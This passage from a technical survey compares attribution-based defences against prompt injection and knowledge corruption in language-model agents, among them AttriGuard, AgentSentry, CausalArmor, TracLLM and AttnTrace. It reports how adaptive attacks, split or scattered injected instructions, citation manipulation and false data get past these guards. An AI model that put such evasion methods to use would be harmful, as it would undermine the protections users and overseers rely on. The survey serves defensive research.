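AttriGuard reduces wrong blocks in two ways. The agent sometimes makes several calls at once in the original run but leaves some of them for later in the replay, which would count as a failure. To prevent this, AttriGuard instructs the agent to make all independent calls together. The language model that reviews partial matches also accepts harmless differences, such as different wording in an email body. Requiring an exact match instead lowered benign utility from 70.59% to 64.71% without stopping any more attacks. For the remaining wrong blocks, He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious call instead of blocking it.

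Replaying each step several times would better estimate how often a call survives, but it would take longer. Even with one replay, AttriGuard increased the average time per task in attacked runs from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama.

### Attacks adjusted to the guard

He and colleagues also tested AttriGuard against an adaptive attack. An automated search received a description of the defence and feedback from it, and had 200 attempts at each of 61 randomly chosen cases. They set AttriGuard to level 3 for this test. These are the results on Gemini-2.5:

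| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0% | 81.97% |
| PIGuard | 4.92% | 52.46% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.51% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.56% |

MELON and AttriGuard both rerun the agent and compare its tool calls, and both stopped every fixed attack. The adaptive attack defeated MELON in 50 of the 61 cases and AttriGuard in four. With 500 attempts per case, it defeated MELON in 55 cases and AttriGuard still in four. On Llama3.3-70B, it succeeded against AttriGuard 9.84% of the time.

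The attack succeeded in four of 61 cases, and with so small a sample its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. He and colleagues also designed the attack themselves, although they adapted it from a method other researchers had used to break many defences.

All the successful attacks were meant to make the agent visit a particular website. For many tasks, visiting one more website is reasonable, so the agent can repeat the call in the replay without any strong instruction to do so. He and colleagues consider these cases ambiguous rather than attribution errors. CausalArmor probably wouldn't have checked these calls at all, since visiting a website only involves reading.

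### AgentSentry

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs a check each time a tool returns something, before the agent acts on it. The check compares up to four versions of the agent's next step, none of which has any effect outside the test. In each version, the agent sees either the user's request or a fixed question about whether the tool content is an attempt to control it, along with either the original tool content or a cleaned copy.

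The fixed question finds the text to clean. It has the model quote any passage that tries to give orders, and ordinary software locates the quoted passages in the tool content and removes their power to instruct, leaving everything else alone. Let $\hat{p}_{\text{orig}}(a)$ be the share of replays that produce the pending action $a$ when the agent sees the user's request and the original content, and $\hat{p}_{\text{clean}}(a)$ the share with the cleaned content. The most important score is

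$$S^L = \hat{p}_{\text{orig}}(a) - \hat{p}_{\text{clean}}(a)$$

Zhang and colleagues use one replay of each kind, so the score is 1 if the action disappears after cleaning and 0 if it remains. A score of 1 raises an alarm if cleaning also removes the action that the fixed question had exposed.

In one AgentSentry example, a user asks an agent to arrange a lunch, and a calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's email. The fixed question exposes this instruction at the first step, where a guard that reacted to every suspicious passage would have interfered. AgentSentry lets the agent continue because it is only looking up a contact, and it still does so after the content is cleaned. AgentSentry allows the second step, creating the lunch event, for the same reason. At the third step, the agent proposes to read the user's unread email, but it no longer does so after the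 content is cleaned. AgentSentry blocks this action, and the agent finishes arranging the lunch from the cleaned content.

AgentSentry can also raise an alarm because of a trend over three steps, or because the agent proposes an action that an earlier check had linked to an injected instruction. The trend rule is crude because steps that AgentSentry can't test count as zeros. Two untested steps followed by a score of 1 therefore look like a rising trend and can set off the alarm, even though only one step provided any evidence. The rule still helps against attacks that develop slowly. In a test where the attacker wanted the agent to collect too much information before sending an authorised message, 7 of 48 attacks succeeded with the rule and 43 without it.

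Zhang and colleagues compared AgentSentry with the other guards on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. Each cell below gives the lowest and highest result among the three models, averaged over three kinds of attack where there was one:

| Guard | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26–39% | 40–58% | 0% |
| MELON | 1–2% | 28–41% | 14–24% |
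| CausalArmor | 12–13% | 48–56% | 45–66% |
| AttriGuard | 2–7% | 68–75% | 21–26% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 72–82% | 2–5% |

AgentSentry stopped all 949 attacks on each model and completed 76.10% of the attacked tasks on average. Much of its usefulness comes from letting the agent continue after an alarm. In 560 office tasks with Qwen3-Max, a version that stopped the task at every alarm also prevented every attack but completed only 55.36% of the tasks, compared with 92.32% for the full method.

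CausalArmor and AttriGuard do much worse here than in the papers that introduced them, which reported attack success rates on AgentDojo of at most 0.62% for CausalArmor and 0% for AttriGuard. The agents were different, and researchers may tune other methods less carefully than their own. Zhang and colleagues may also have had to rebuild parts of CausalArmor, as Ahad and colleagues did. Some of AttriGuard's gap probably comes from differences in which attacks were included. The original evaluation left out 62 of 944 attacks (6.6%) that He and colleagues considered outside the method's purpose, while Zhang and colleagues report results for AgentDojo's full set of 949.

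CausalArmor's high false-alarm rate is easier to believe because Ahad and colleagues found that ordinary tool use often triggers the default rule. The rate counts every intervention, including harmless rewrites. With GPT-4o, CausalArmor intervened in 57.73% of ordinary tasks, but the share of tasks completed fell only from 78.35% to 71.13%.

AgentSentry was less reliable on a separate set of 96 long tasks, where injected text had to persist through up to 24 steps, pass through the agent's memory or combine with text from other sources. Eleven attacks succeeded (11.46%), compared with 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard. Zhang and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at particular parts of AgentSentry. Of the 19 that worked on the undefended agent, two also worked against AgentSentry. Both used a false recipient that looked like ordinary data.

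It takes about as long as AttriGuard. On ordinary tasks, the average time rose from 17 to 38 seconds.

### Harm that these guards don't cover

CausalArmor and AttriGuard act only when the agent proposes a tool call, so neither protects a user from harm done in text alone, such as a biased paper review written without a tool call. He et al. explicitly exclude such cases. AgentSentry can catch some of them because it checks tool content as it arrives. In one travel task, hotel reviews contained a hidden instruction to recommend a particular hotel in the final answer. AgentSentry removed the instruction's influence, and the agent compared the hotels without the false recommendation.

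AttriGuard also excludes tasks that the user hands over completely to untrusted content. If a user tells an agent to do everything on a to-do list, an attacker who can edit the list only has to add an item. The agent then follows the user's request by following the attacker's, and attribution can't separate the two. Partial delegation is still in scope. Suppose the user asks the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it isn't. The page's language is allowed to determine which of them gets the email, but an email to Carol would need a further instruction, which the weakened replay should expose.

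False information is harder to stop because it can cause a harmful action without giving any orders. An attacker might change the account number in Alice's contact details and add no instruction. AttriGuard's rewriting is supposed to preserve numbers, so the agent would probably make the same transfer in the replay. AgentSentry would find no command to remove. CausalArmor might flag the contact details for having too much influence, but it might equally flag genuine ones. Its rewriting model is also instructed to keep facts that the user's task needs, so the false account number would probably still be there when the agent chose its action again.

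## How the methods compare when their scores decide what is removed

The agent benchmarks compare whole defences, so a good result may come from the attribution, the rewriting or the rule for blocking calls. To compare the attribution methods themselves, a researcher has to keep the edit the same and change only the scores that guide it.

### How to test a method

A fair test has five steps:

1. Plant text that makes the model produce a chosen bad output, and measure how often the attack works.
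2. Score every piece of the input with each method.
3. Remove the same number of top-ranked pieces for each method, run the model again and measure attack success.
4. Do the same with randomly chosen pieces of equal number and size.
5. Apply the same removal to clean inputs and count how many ordinary tasks the model still completes.

The random control measures how much of the protection comes from disturbing the input at all. For Token Highlighter on Vicuna, this was nearly a third. The clean inputs matter because a defence could stop every attack in a document by removing the whole document.

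Wang and colleagues carried out much of this test for TracLLM and reused the set-up for AttnTrace. They took 100 long documents from each of three datasets and had GPT-3.5 write a wrong answer to each document's question. At five random positions in each document, they inserted an instruction to give that answer. Each method had to return five 100-word passages. Precision is the share of returned passages that contain planted text, and recall is the share of passages containing planted text that the method returned.

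Some instructions spanned two passages, so the average document had about six malicious passages. A method that returns only five passages can therefore reach at most about 82% recall.

### Finding the planted text

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The MuSiQue test uses prompt injection, on questions that need facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The HotpotQA test uses knowledge corruption, with five false documents among 50 retrieved texts. The random row shows the results expected by chance for the number of malicious passages in each test.

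| Method | MuSiQue precision | Seconds | HotpotQA precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.05 | – | 0.10 | – |
| Gradients | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Asking the model to cite | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Shapley, few orders | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| Averaged attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
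| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Single-text contribution | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

On MuSiQue, gradients did no better than chance. Wang and colleagues suspect that gradients become noisy in long contexts, but the result also depends on the model, since precision on the same dataset was 0.42 with GLM-4-9B. With Qwen-2-7B, precision in the knowledge corruption tests was between 0.00 and 0.03, which is worse than chance. This version of the method adds up the gradient sizes of all the tokens in a text, so it favours long texts. That could explain the low precision if the planted documents were shorter than the genuine ones. TRACE, which ranks tokens within each document instead of adding up their gradient sizes, got much better results from gradients on this kind of attack.

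Gradients scored low here, but in the backdoor experiments on BERT they located nonsense words far better than attention did. The BERT inputs were film reviews, whereas these documents average more than 11,000 words, so a ranking of methods on short inputs may not hold for long ones.

Leave-one-out scores low largely because of how the test is set up. Any one of the five instructions is usually enough to produce the wrong answer, so removing a single passage changes little. If an attacker planted only one instruction, it would be much easier to find with leave-one-out.

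The Shapley figure comes from using only five random orders on MuSiQue, which Wang and colleagues chose to keep the running time close to TracLLM's. With 20 orders, the Shapley method's precision rose to 0.95, slightly above TracLLM's, but it took 1,876 seconds, so TracLLM's advantage is speed.

ContextCite was given 500 runs instead of the usual 64 and still reached a precision of only 0.72 on MuSiQue. A much simpler method had the same precision without ever running the model under investigation. It uses an embedding model from OpenAI to rank passages by how similar their meaning is to the output. The planted instruction contains the wrong answer word for word, so the test partly favors methods that find text resembling the output. Ranking by similarity would help much less against, for example, an instruction to forward the latest email.

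AttnTrace came first on both datasets. On HotpotQA, 95% of the texts it returned were malicious, compared with 80% for TracLLM, and AttnTrace was about 17 times faster. Its lead in accuracy partly depends on the model and the attack. With Qwen-2-7B, the two methods were almost level on MuSiQue, at 0.93 and 0.94, but AttnTrace still led 0.99 to 0.89 on HotpotQA.

### Attacks that need several texts together

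In the table, single-text contribution matches TracLLM on MuSiQue in only about four seconds, but each planted instruction there works without the others. Its recall was only 14% on pairs of injected texts that work only together, compared with 95% for TracLLM. On similar pairs in knowledge corruption attacks, its recall was 36%, compared with 91% for TracLLM. These paired attacks succeeded 65% and 75% of the time, respectively, on GPT-4o-mini, so they are a practical threat, at least to that model.

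AttnTrace also handled these attacks well. Wang and colleagues report 98% recall in 21 seconds for prompt injection and 99% recall in 9 seconds for knowledge corruption. TracLLM took 389 and 150 seconds in the same comparison.

Standard benchmarks can badly mislead a defender choosing a traceback method. A defender who saw only the standard results would probably have picked RAGOrigin, a method for retrieval systems that scores each text independently, over AttnTrace. RAGOrigin matched AttnTrace's precision of 0.99 on the five-instruction MuSiQue test in less than half the time, and it did slightly better on all three knowledge corruption datasets. But when Wang and colleagues divided each injected instruction into four segments and scattered them through the document, RAGOrigin's precision fell to 0.33 and AttnTrace's to 0.78. This test is somewhat artificial, since they left out the user's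 instruction because the model otherwise resisted the attack fairly well.

### Asking the model for its sources

The approach that takes the least computation is to number the texts and ask a model which ones led to its answer. This doesn't require gradients, attention weights or repeatedly removing texts, and many products already show citations.

Llama-3.1-8B was poor at this on MuSiQue, with a precision of 0.22. GPT-4o did much better, with 0.74. In the knowledge corruption tests it beat TracLLM on HotpotQA and was only 0.01 behind on the other two datasets:

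| Dataset | GPT-4o's citations | GPT-4o's citations, under manipulation | TracLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (injection) | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| NarrativeQA (injection) | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| QMSum (injection) | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| NQ (corruption) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| HotpotQA (corruption) | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| MS-MARCO (corruption) | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The middle column shows precision when the planted text was also written to influence the citations. Precision fell in every case, and on MS-MARCO it fell by more than half. A model that an attacker has misled into a false answer is unreliable at identifying the source of that answer, because it reads the attacker's text again while it writes the citations.

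GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may cite more accurately and resist this manipulation better. But a defender would need to test their resistance with attacks aimed at the citations, since high accuracy on ordinary documents wouldn't show that a model resists such attacks.

### Attack success after removal

Precision and recall measure whether a method finds the planted text, but a defender cares more about whether the attack still works after removal. Each paper reports the attack success rate after removal for its own method. The attacks in the next table are six versions of the same injected instruction, each planted three times in MuSiQue documents. The success rates before removal are identical in the two papers, which makes the results easier to compare. Both methods removed five passages, and the model was again Llama-3.1-8B.

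| Attack | Success before | TracLLM recall | Success after | AttnTrace recall | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 77% | 86% | 3% | 93% | 1% |
| Context Ignoring | 83% | 83% | 3% | 89% | 1% |
| Escape Characters | 81% | 88% | 2% | 93% | 1% |
| Fake Completion | 66% | 84% | 2% | 94% | 3% |
| Combined Attack | 86% | 84% | 4% | 92% | 1% |
| Neural Exec | 57% | 93% | 2% | 93% | 3% |

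AttnTrace's average recall was six percentage points higher than TracLLM's (92% against 86%), but this gave very little extra protection here. After removal, attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time on average with AttnTrace and 2.7% with TracLLM. With 100 documents, that is a difference of one document per attack. AttnTrace left slightly more attacks working in two of the six cases, including Fake Completion, where its recall was ten points higher.

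One reason is that recall counts each fragment of a split instruction separately. If each document had three working instructions and a method found each one 86% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would survive in 36% of documents, and attack success should be far above 3%. Most of the passages TracLLM missed were probably the smaller parts of instructions split across two passages, which have no effect once the rest is removed.

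When Wang and colleagues split the documents into paragraphs, TracLLM found 99% of the malicious pieces. It found only 54% when they split the documents into sentences, yet attack success after removal was 1% in both cases.

In knowledge corruption attacks, the model sometimes gives the attacker's chosen answer even without an attack, so removal can't be expected to lower attack success to zero. On HotpotQA, TracLLM lowered attack success from 68% to 19%, close to the 17% rate without an attack. On NQ, TracLLM lowered it from 50% to 7% and AttnTrace lowered it from 49% to 4%, compared with 5% or 6% without an attack. TracLLM did less well on MS-MARCO, where 16% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 9% without an attack.

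The text may also repeat something the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, and found that none could separate what the context supplied from what the model already knew. Removing a text with a high score can therefore leave the output unchanged.

Both methods also worked on attacks against the memory of an agent that handles health records. Across five versions of the attack, either method reduced the success rate from between 74% and 93% to at most 7%. Here TracLLM did slightly better, with an average success rate of 1.8% after removal, compared with 4.0% for AttnTrace.

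### What the removal tests leave out

Neither paper appears to report attack success after removal for the rival methods, so it is unclear how many attacks would have survived if ContextCite or single-text contribution had chosen the passages to remove. The closest comparison is the experiment on image jailbreaks by Zhang and colleagues, who kept the masking the same and changed only the gradient score. The choice of score affected the results, but less than whether they masked at all.

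The papers also lack a random control, though a rough calculation suggests it would have made little difference. A MuSiQue document has about 112 passages. If three of them each contain a working instruction, deleting five passages at random would remove at least one of the three in about 13% of documents, and all three in fewer than one in 20,000. Random deletion should therefore have left attack success close to 77%. The random control mattered much more for Token Highlighter, because that method alters a quarter of the prompt.

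The lack of a usefulness test is a more serious gap. With three planted instructions, about a third of the passages that each method removed were clean. They were removed because they scored highly, and on MuSiQue they might contain a fact needed for the correct answer. An attack counts as defeated whenever the wrong answer disappears, even if the model then outputs "I don't know".

Removing the top five passages from every document would be worse still, because a clean document also has five top-ranked passages, and they are probably the evidence for a correct answer. Both papers avoid this problem by assuming that someone has already noticed a bad output. A live defence would need a separate way to decide when to remove anything.

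Wang and colleagues combined AttnTrace with DataSentinel, a detector for injected instructions. On its own, DataSentinel raised a false alarm on every clean MuSiQue document, probably because its developers had not trained it on long texts. When they ran it on only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, false alarms fell to 6%, and it missed between 0% and 21% of successful attacks, depending on the type of attack. Here, attribution was more useful for choosing which text a detector should check than for directly choosing what to delete.

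Speed also limits where these methods can work. AttnTrace usually takes 10 to 20 seconds, which is fine for an investigation but slow for an agent that must check every action. A defender with enough hardware could process its 30 random subsets in parallel, each taking about a second or less.

### Whether faithfulness scores predict protection

No published study appears to have tested whether faithfulness scores predict the success of a safety intervention on the same inputs. Several results suggest that the answer depends on the kind of faithfulness measured.

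Leave-one-out is perfectly faithful to single deletions, because each score is the measured effect of a deletion. Yet on MuSiQue, only 17% of the passages it returned were malicious. Single-text contribution never tests a deletion, but 94% of the passages it returned were malicious. A defender who chose the method more faithful to single deletions would have chosen the worse one for this attack.

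Comprehensiveness should be a better guide if the researcher removes the same passages the defender would, because it then measures how much less likely the bad response becomes, which is close to what the defender wants to know. But the probability of the original response might fall from 90% to 1% while the model still gives the user the same false answer in different words.

Other measures are less relevant to the defender's problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists several that are not equivalent. One checks whether the scores add up to the total change in the output. Integrated gradients pass this check by design, so passing it is no evidence that the scores identify the right passage to delete.

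Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, show how much the answer depends on the edit. They keep the 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest, edit the rest, and measure how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for its answer on the full input, $s(x_r)$ is the score after the edit, and $s(\emptyset)$ is the score with no text. In their example, a model scores a film review 0.78 for being positive. The score is 0.72 with only the words "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with no text, so the two words retain $0.22 / 0.28$, or 79%, of the prediction. If words from other reviews fill the gaps, the score is 0.61 and the two words retain 39%.

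They then compare each result with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the method beats. In the example, it was 92% when they deleted the other words and 68% when they replaced them. The gap can be much larger, as it was for Llama-3.2 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. A researcher would call the same scores faithful with deletion but worse than random with replacement.

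Basu and Chakraborty used deletion to test attention and gradients on seven language models and four English tasks, for a total of 56 combinations. In 18 of them, the method did worse than random choice. Most of these failures involved gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence. Many of the failures would have gone unnoticed without the random sets for comparison. In a related test on steps of written reasoning, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a high comprehensiveness score of 0.95 on one set of questions, but a win rate of only 19%. Removing almost any steps damaged the answer, and removing random ones usually damaged it more.

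These results are a good reason to include random controls and to test the exact edit a defender plans to use. They can't be used to rank methods for security work, because the main experiments keep the highest-scoring tokens, whereas a defender removes them, and none of the inputs contained an attack.

Agreement between methods is no substitute for such a test. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied internal components of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, instead of input tokens. They trained a small classifier to judge film reviews from these components and scored each component's importance with SHAP (which approximates Shapley values), integrated gradients, and a version of gradient times input. They then strengthened one component at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far its next-word prediction moved between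 "wonderful" and "awful".

The three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. They correlated with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28, and none reliably predicted the direction of those effects. All three methods could make the same mistake about a component, so their agreement could give a defender false confidence.

Part of the mismatch may arise because the scores explain the classifier's judgment, while the measured effects are in GPT-2's own predictions. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this setup because they wanted to know whether the scores describe the language model. But with this setup, the weak correlations don't show that the methods misdescribed the classifier.

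A second experiment in the paper is more encouraging for finding planted text. When the researchers added a positive or negative clause to neutral sentences, the scores ranked a changed component above an unchanged one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they instead deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, the figure was 52%. An injected instruction is an addition, so it is the easier case. Attribution may be much less helpful when a model misbehaves because something is missing, such as a safety instruction that has dropped out of a long conversation.

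Madsen and colleagues raise a broader objection, based on earlier research rather than new measurements. Two models with the same accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input, so even a faithful explanation may describe only the model that training happened to produce. This is a concern for anyone who scores one model's input with another, because the two models may rely on different tokens.

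AttnTrace uses Llama-3.1-8B's attention to trace the outputs of models whose weights are private. Removing the passages that this attention ranked highest cut attack success on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. For five other private models, success fell from 38–82% to at most 3%. A planted instruction is a strong cause that many models respond to, so a defender can find it without an accurate account of any one model. A subtler cause that affects only some models would probably be much harder to find this way.

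## When a wrong attribution becomes a safety failure

An attribution error becomes a safety failure only if the harmful output or action still happens after the defender's edit. That depends on the attribution scores, how broad the edit is, whether other text can cause the same harm, and what the model has already written.

### When the scores miss the cause

In the simplest failure, the scores point to the wrong text, so the defender edits something harmless and the attack still works. In Wang and colleagues' tests on long stories, gradients found 5% of the passages containing planted instructions and leave-one-out found 18%. On meeting transcripts, they found 6% and 15%. One planted copy was usually enough for the attack to succeed, so deleting the passages that gradients ranked highest would almost certainly not have stopped it.

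Wang and colleagues don't report that deletion. But in the backdoor experiments on BERT, about twice as many nonsense-word attacks still worked when the deleted words were chosen by attention rather than by gradients, which were more accurate.

Some causes are easy to miss because the action looks legitimate. He et al. distinguish attacks that need an extra tool from attacks that only change a detail of a call the user asked for, such as the text that an agent publishes. They consider the second kind harder to stop because restricting the agent's tools doesn't help. The user's request causes most of such a call, so a defense that scores the call as a whole can correctly attribute it to the user and still allow the attacker's change.

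Attackers can also manipulate attribution scores, which is one reason Kim and colleagues advise defenders to keep the details of their scoring model confidential.

### Questions that some scores can't answer

For some attribution methods, certain questions about a model can't be reliably answered from the scores, however carefully they are computed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

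Suppose a user wants to know whether the output changes when one feature moves by up to a distance $\delta$. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly concluding that it does, and specificity is the probability of correctly concluding that it doesn't, each taken for the least favourable model. If the user relies only on a complete and linear score, then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

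A coin toss reaches 1 without looking at the model at all.

An example with one feature shows why. Take an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, and compare two models:

$$f_A(x) = 5 \min(x, 1) \qquad f_B(x) = 5 \max(x - 1,\, 0)$$

Both models output 5 at the real input and 0 at the baseline, so completeness gives the feature a score of 5 in each. But halving the input to 1 leaves the first model's output at 5 and lowers the second's to 0. The score therefore doesn't show whether this edit would change the output completely or not at all. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the proof can use models that respond to only one of them.

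In the worst case, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros could be useless for predicting the effect of soft removal, which shrinks an embedding part of the way to zero. If the input has a single feature, the score does correctly predict the effect of setting it all the way to zero, but this isn't guaranteed with more features.

The theorem has conditions:

- The feature must be able to take many values, not just a few.
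- The baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
- The possible models must include a wide range of functions made of straight-line pieces, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent.

It is also a worst-case result, so integrated gradients may still be informative about some trained networks, and a user who knows more about the model may do better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks, none of them language models, on each of eight small datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested how well attribution methods could tell whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

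People base serious decisions on such scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a trial's measure of patient survival. Bilodeau's team shows that a near-zero score doesn't guarantee this conclusion, but not that it was wrong.

### Removal tests that escape the theorem

The theorem does not apply to plain gradients when the change to the input is small enough, but defenders rarely make changes that small. Rerunning the model on the changed input avoids this limit for changes of any size, because the user measures the effect of the change directly instead of inferring it from an attribution score.

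Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when the user doesn't know which change matters. If $\varepsilon$ is the smallest effect worth detecting and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the output can change, then $n$ runs at random values of one feature give perfect specificity and

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each run has at least a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so five runs reveal it at least 92% of the time. For ten features together, the estimate is about 20,000 runs. A defender who has already chosen an edit has a much easier task, because they can test it directly by running the edited prompt.

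Leave-one-out and single-text contribution avoid the theorem's limitation in this way, but only for the inputs they test. The theorem doesn't cover Shapley values computed over whole texts because, although these values are complete and linear, each text is either present or absent. They can still mislead a defender about the effect of deleting one text, as they did with the redundant pair. ContextCite also falls outside the theorem because its weights needn't add up to the total effect, but its predictions can still be wrong.

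CausalArmor uses a small stand-in model to measure the effect of removing parts of the input, so its measurements are direct evidence only about that model. AttriGuard reruns the agent itself, which avoids this problem but adds the noise of a second run.

### When a broad edit makes up for wrong scores

Poor attribution can still lead to good protection if the edit covers enough text. Most of the words that AttDef masked were harmless, yet it still stopped most backdoor attacks. On LLaMA-2, weakening random tokens protected the model almost as well as Token Highlighter did.

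A very large margin has a similar effect on CausalArmor, because it makes the guard rewrite every tool result. With a margin of 5, random scores between 0 and 1 would protect the user as well as the real ones do, since all the protection comes from the rewriting. Kim and colleagues note that a higher margin doesn't always improve results, because each extra rewrite may alter legitimate information that helps the agent with the user's task.

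AttriGuard doesn't rank pieces of text in the first place, so it can block an attack without identifying the responsible sentence.

Protection therefore does not require faithful scores for individual tokens or passages. These scores are more useful for limiting damage to the rest of the prompt, which matters most when the input is long and the user needs nearly all of it.

### When other text can cause the same harm

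Accurate scores can still mislead a defender when any one of several texts is enough to cause the harm. Leave-one-out then correctly gives each text a score near zero, but a defender who concludes that no text is responsible will leave the whole attack in place.

These scores are perfectly faithful to single deletions, so that kind of faithfulness is not enough for protection. Yuan and colleagues also found the problem in ordinary documents with GPT-6.1 Sol, so it is not limited to planted text or old models.

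The defender has to delete all of these texts to stop the output. A faithful score for deleting them together would be useful, but someone has to think of testing that combination, and even 20 passages have more than a million possible combinations. Kim and colleagues list joint effects among CausalArmor's limitations and suggest group scores as future work.

### When the defender finds the cause but the edit fails

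Even when the attribution is correct, the edit can be too weak to stop an attack. Token Highlighter lost its protection against one role-play jailbreak when it shrank the same tokens slightly less, and AttriGuard's gentlest level of rewriting let some attacks through.

An attack can also persist through the agent's earlier reasoning after the defender has cleaned the attack's source, so CausalArmor erases that reasoning. Without the erasure, attacks succeeded about six times as often. Kim and colleagues' risk bound, which helps explain the difference, depends on $\beta + \gamma$, where $\beta$ is the agent's preference for the user's action without the rewritten tool results and $\gamma$ is the amount those results add to that preference.

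Suppose the rewritten notice from the landlord favours the user's action by 1, so $\gamma = 1$. If the agent has already written that it must pay the stranger, it might favour the malicious payment by 3 even without the notice, so $\beta = -3$. The sum is −2, so the malicious payment is $e^2$ (about seven) times as likely as the user's action. If erasing the reasoning raises $\beta$ to 5, with the same attribution and the same rewritten notice, the sum is 6 and the malicious payment is only 0.25% as likely as the user's action.

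### Finding where a fact is stored and changing it

Research on editing facts in models provides an early example of accurate localisation that didn't help anyone choose an edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts already stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

Causal tracing is a method for locating facts in a model's layers. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Causal tracing then copies the original vectors from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Layers that restore more of it are thought to carry more information about the fact.

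They then edited each fact at one layer at a time using ROME, a method that changes a layer's weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The edits did not tend to work better at layers with larger tracing effects, so causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

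This result may partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment with four editing methods and five kinds of edit. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2%. It helped very little even with erasing a fact, the task most like removing a harmful cause.

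They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override information the model stored at another.

### Later tests of localisation

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) later found a stronger connection between localisation and editing in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Editing components chosen by their effect on the output often worked no better than updating the whole model, as Hase and colleagues' results would suggest. But editing the layers where the model looks up a fact produced changes that lasted better when the researchers asked the question in a different format or retrained the model on some of the original facts.

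*Where Identity Lives* (2026) also supports localisation. It studies how to make models that read images forget particular people. Updating the layers that tracing ranked highest removed much of the target information and kept most of the rest, while updating random layers removed it only by ruining other knowledge. The tracing results also had a strong peak at the attention layers, but updating those layers removed almost nothing.

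In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of whether the place where a model stores a fact is also the better place to remove it. They inserted 36 made-up facts through known sets of weights, then scored where each fact was stored. The scores were nearly perfect (0.981, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But editing where the fact was stored was the better choice for only 17 of the 36 facts, while always editing through a small set of added weights was better for 35.

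A successful edit is also weak evidence that the location was right. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a standard edit, editing heads chosen for their connection with truthfulness worked much better than editing random ones. With the best edit they could find for each set, random heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these single-head edits were each as effective as retraining the whole model.

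Localisation results can also go out of date. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns that further training changes which components matter, so results from the original model may be a poor guide to later updates. Similarly, LOCA's choices on jailbreaks improved when it rescored the remaining changes after each edit.

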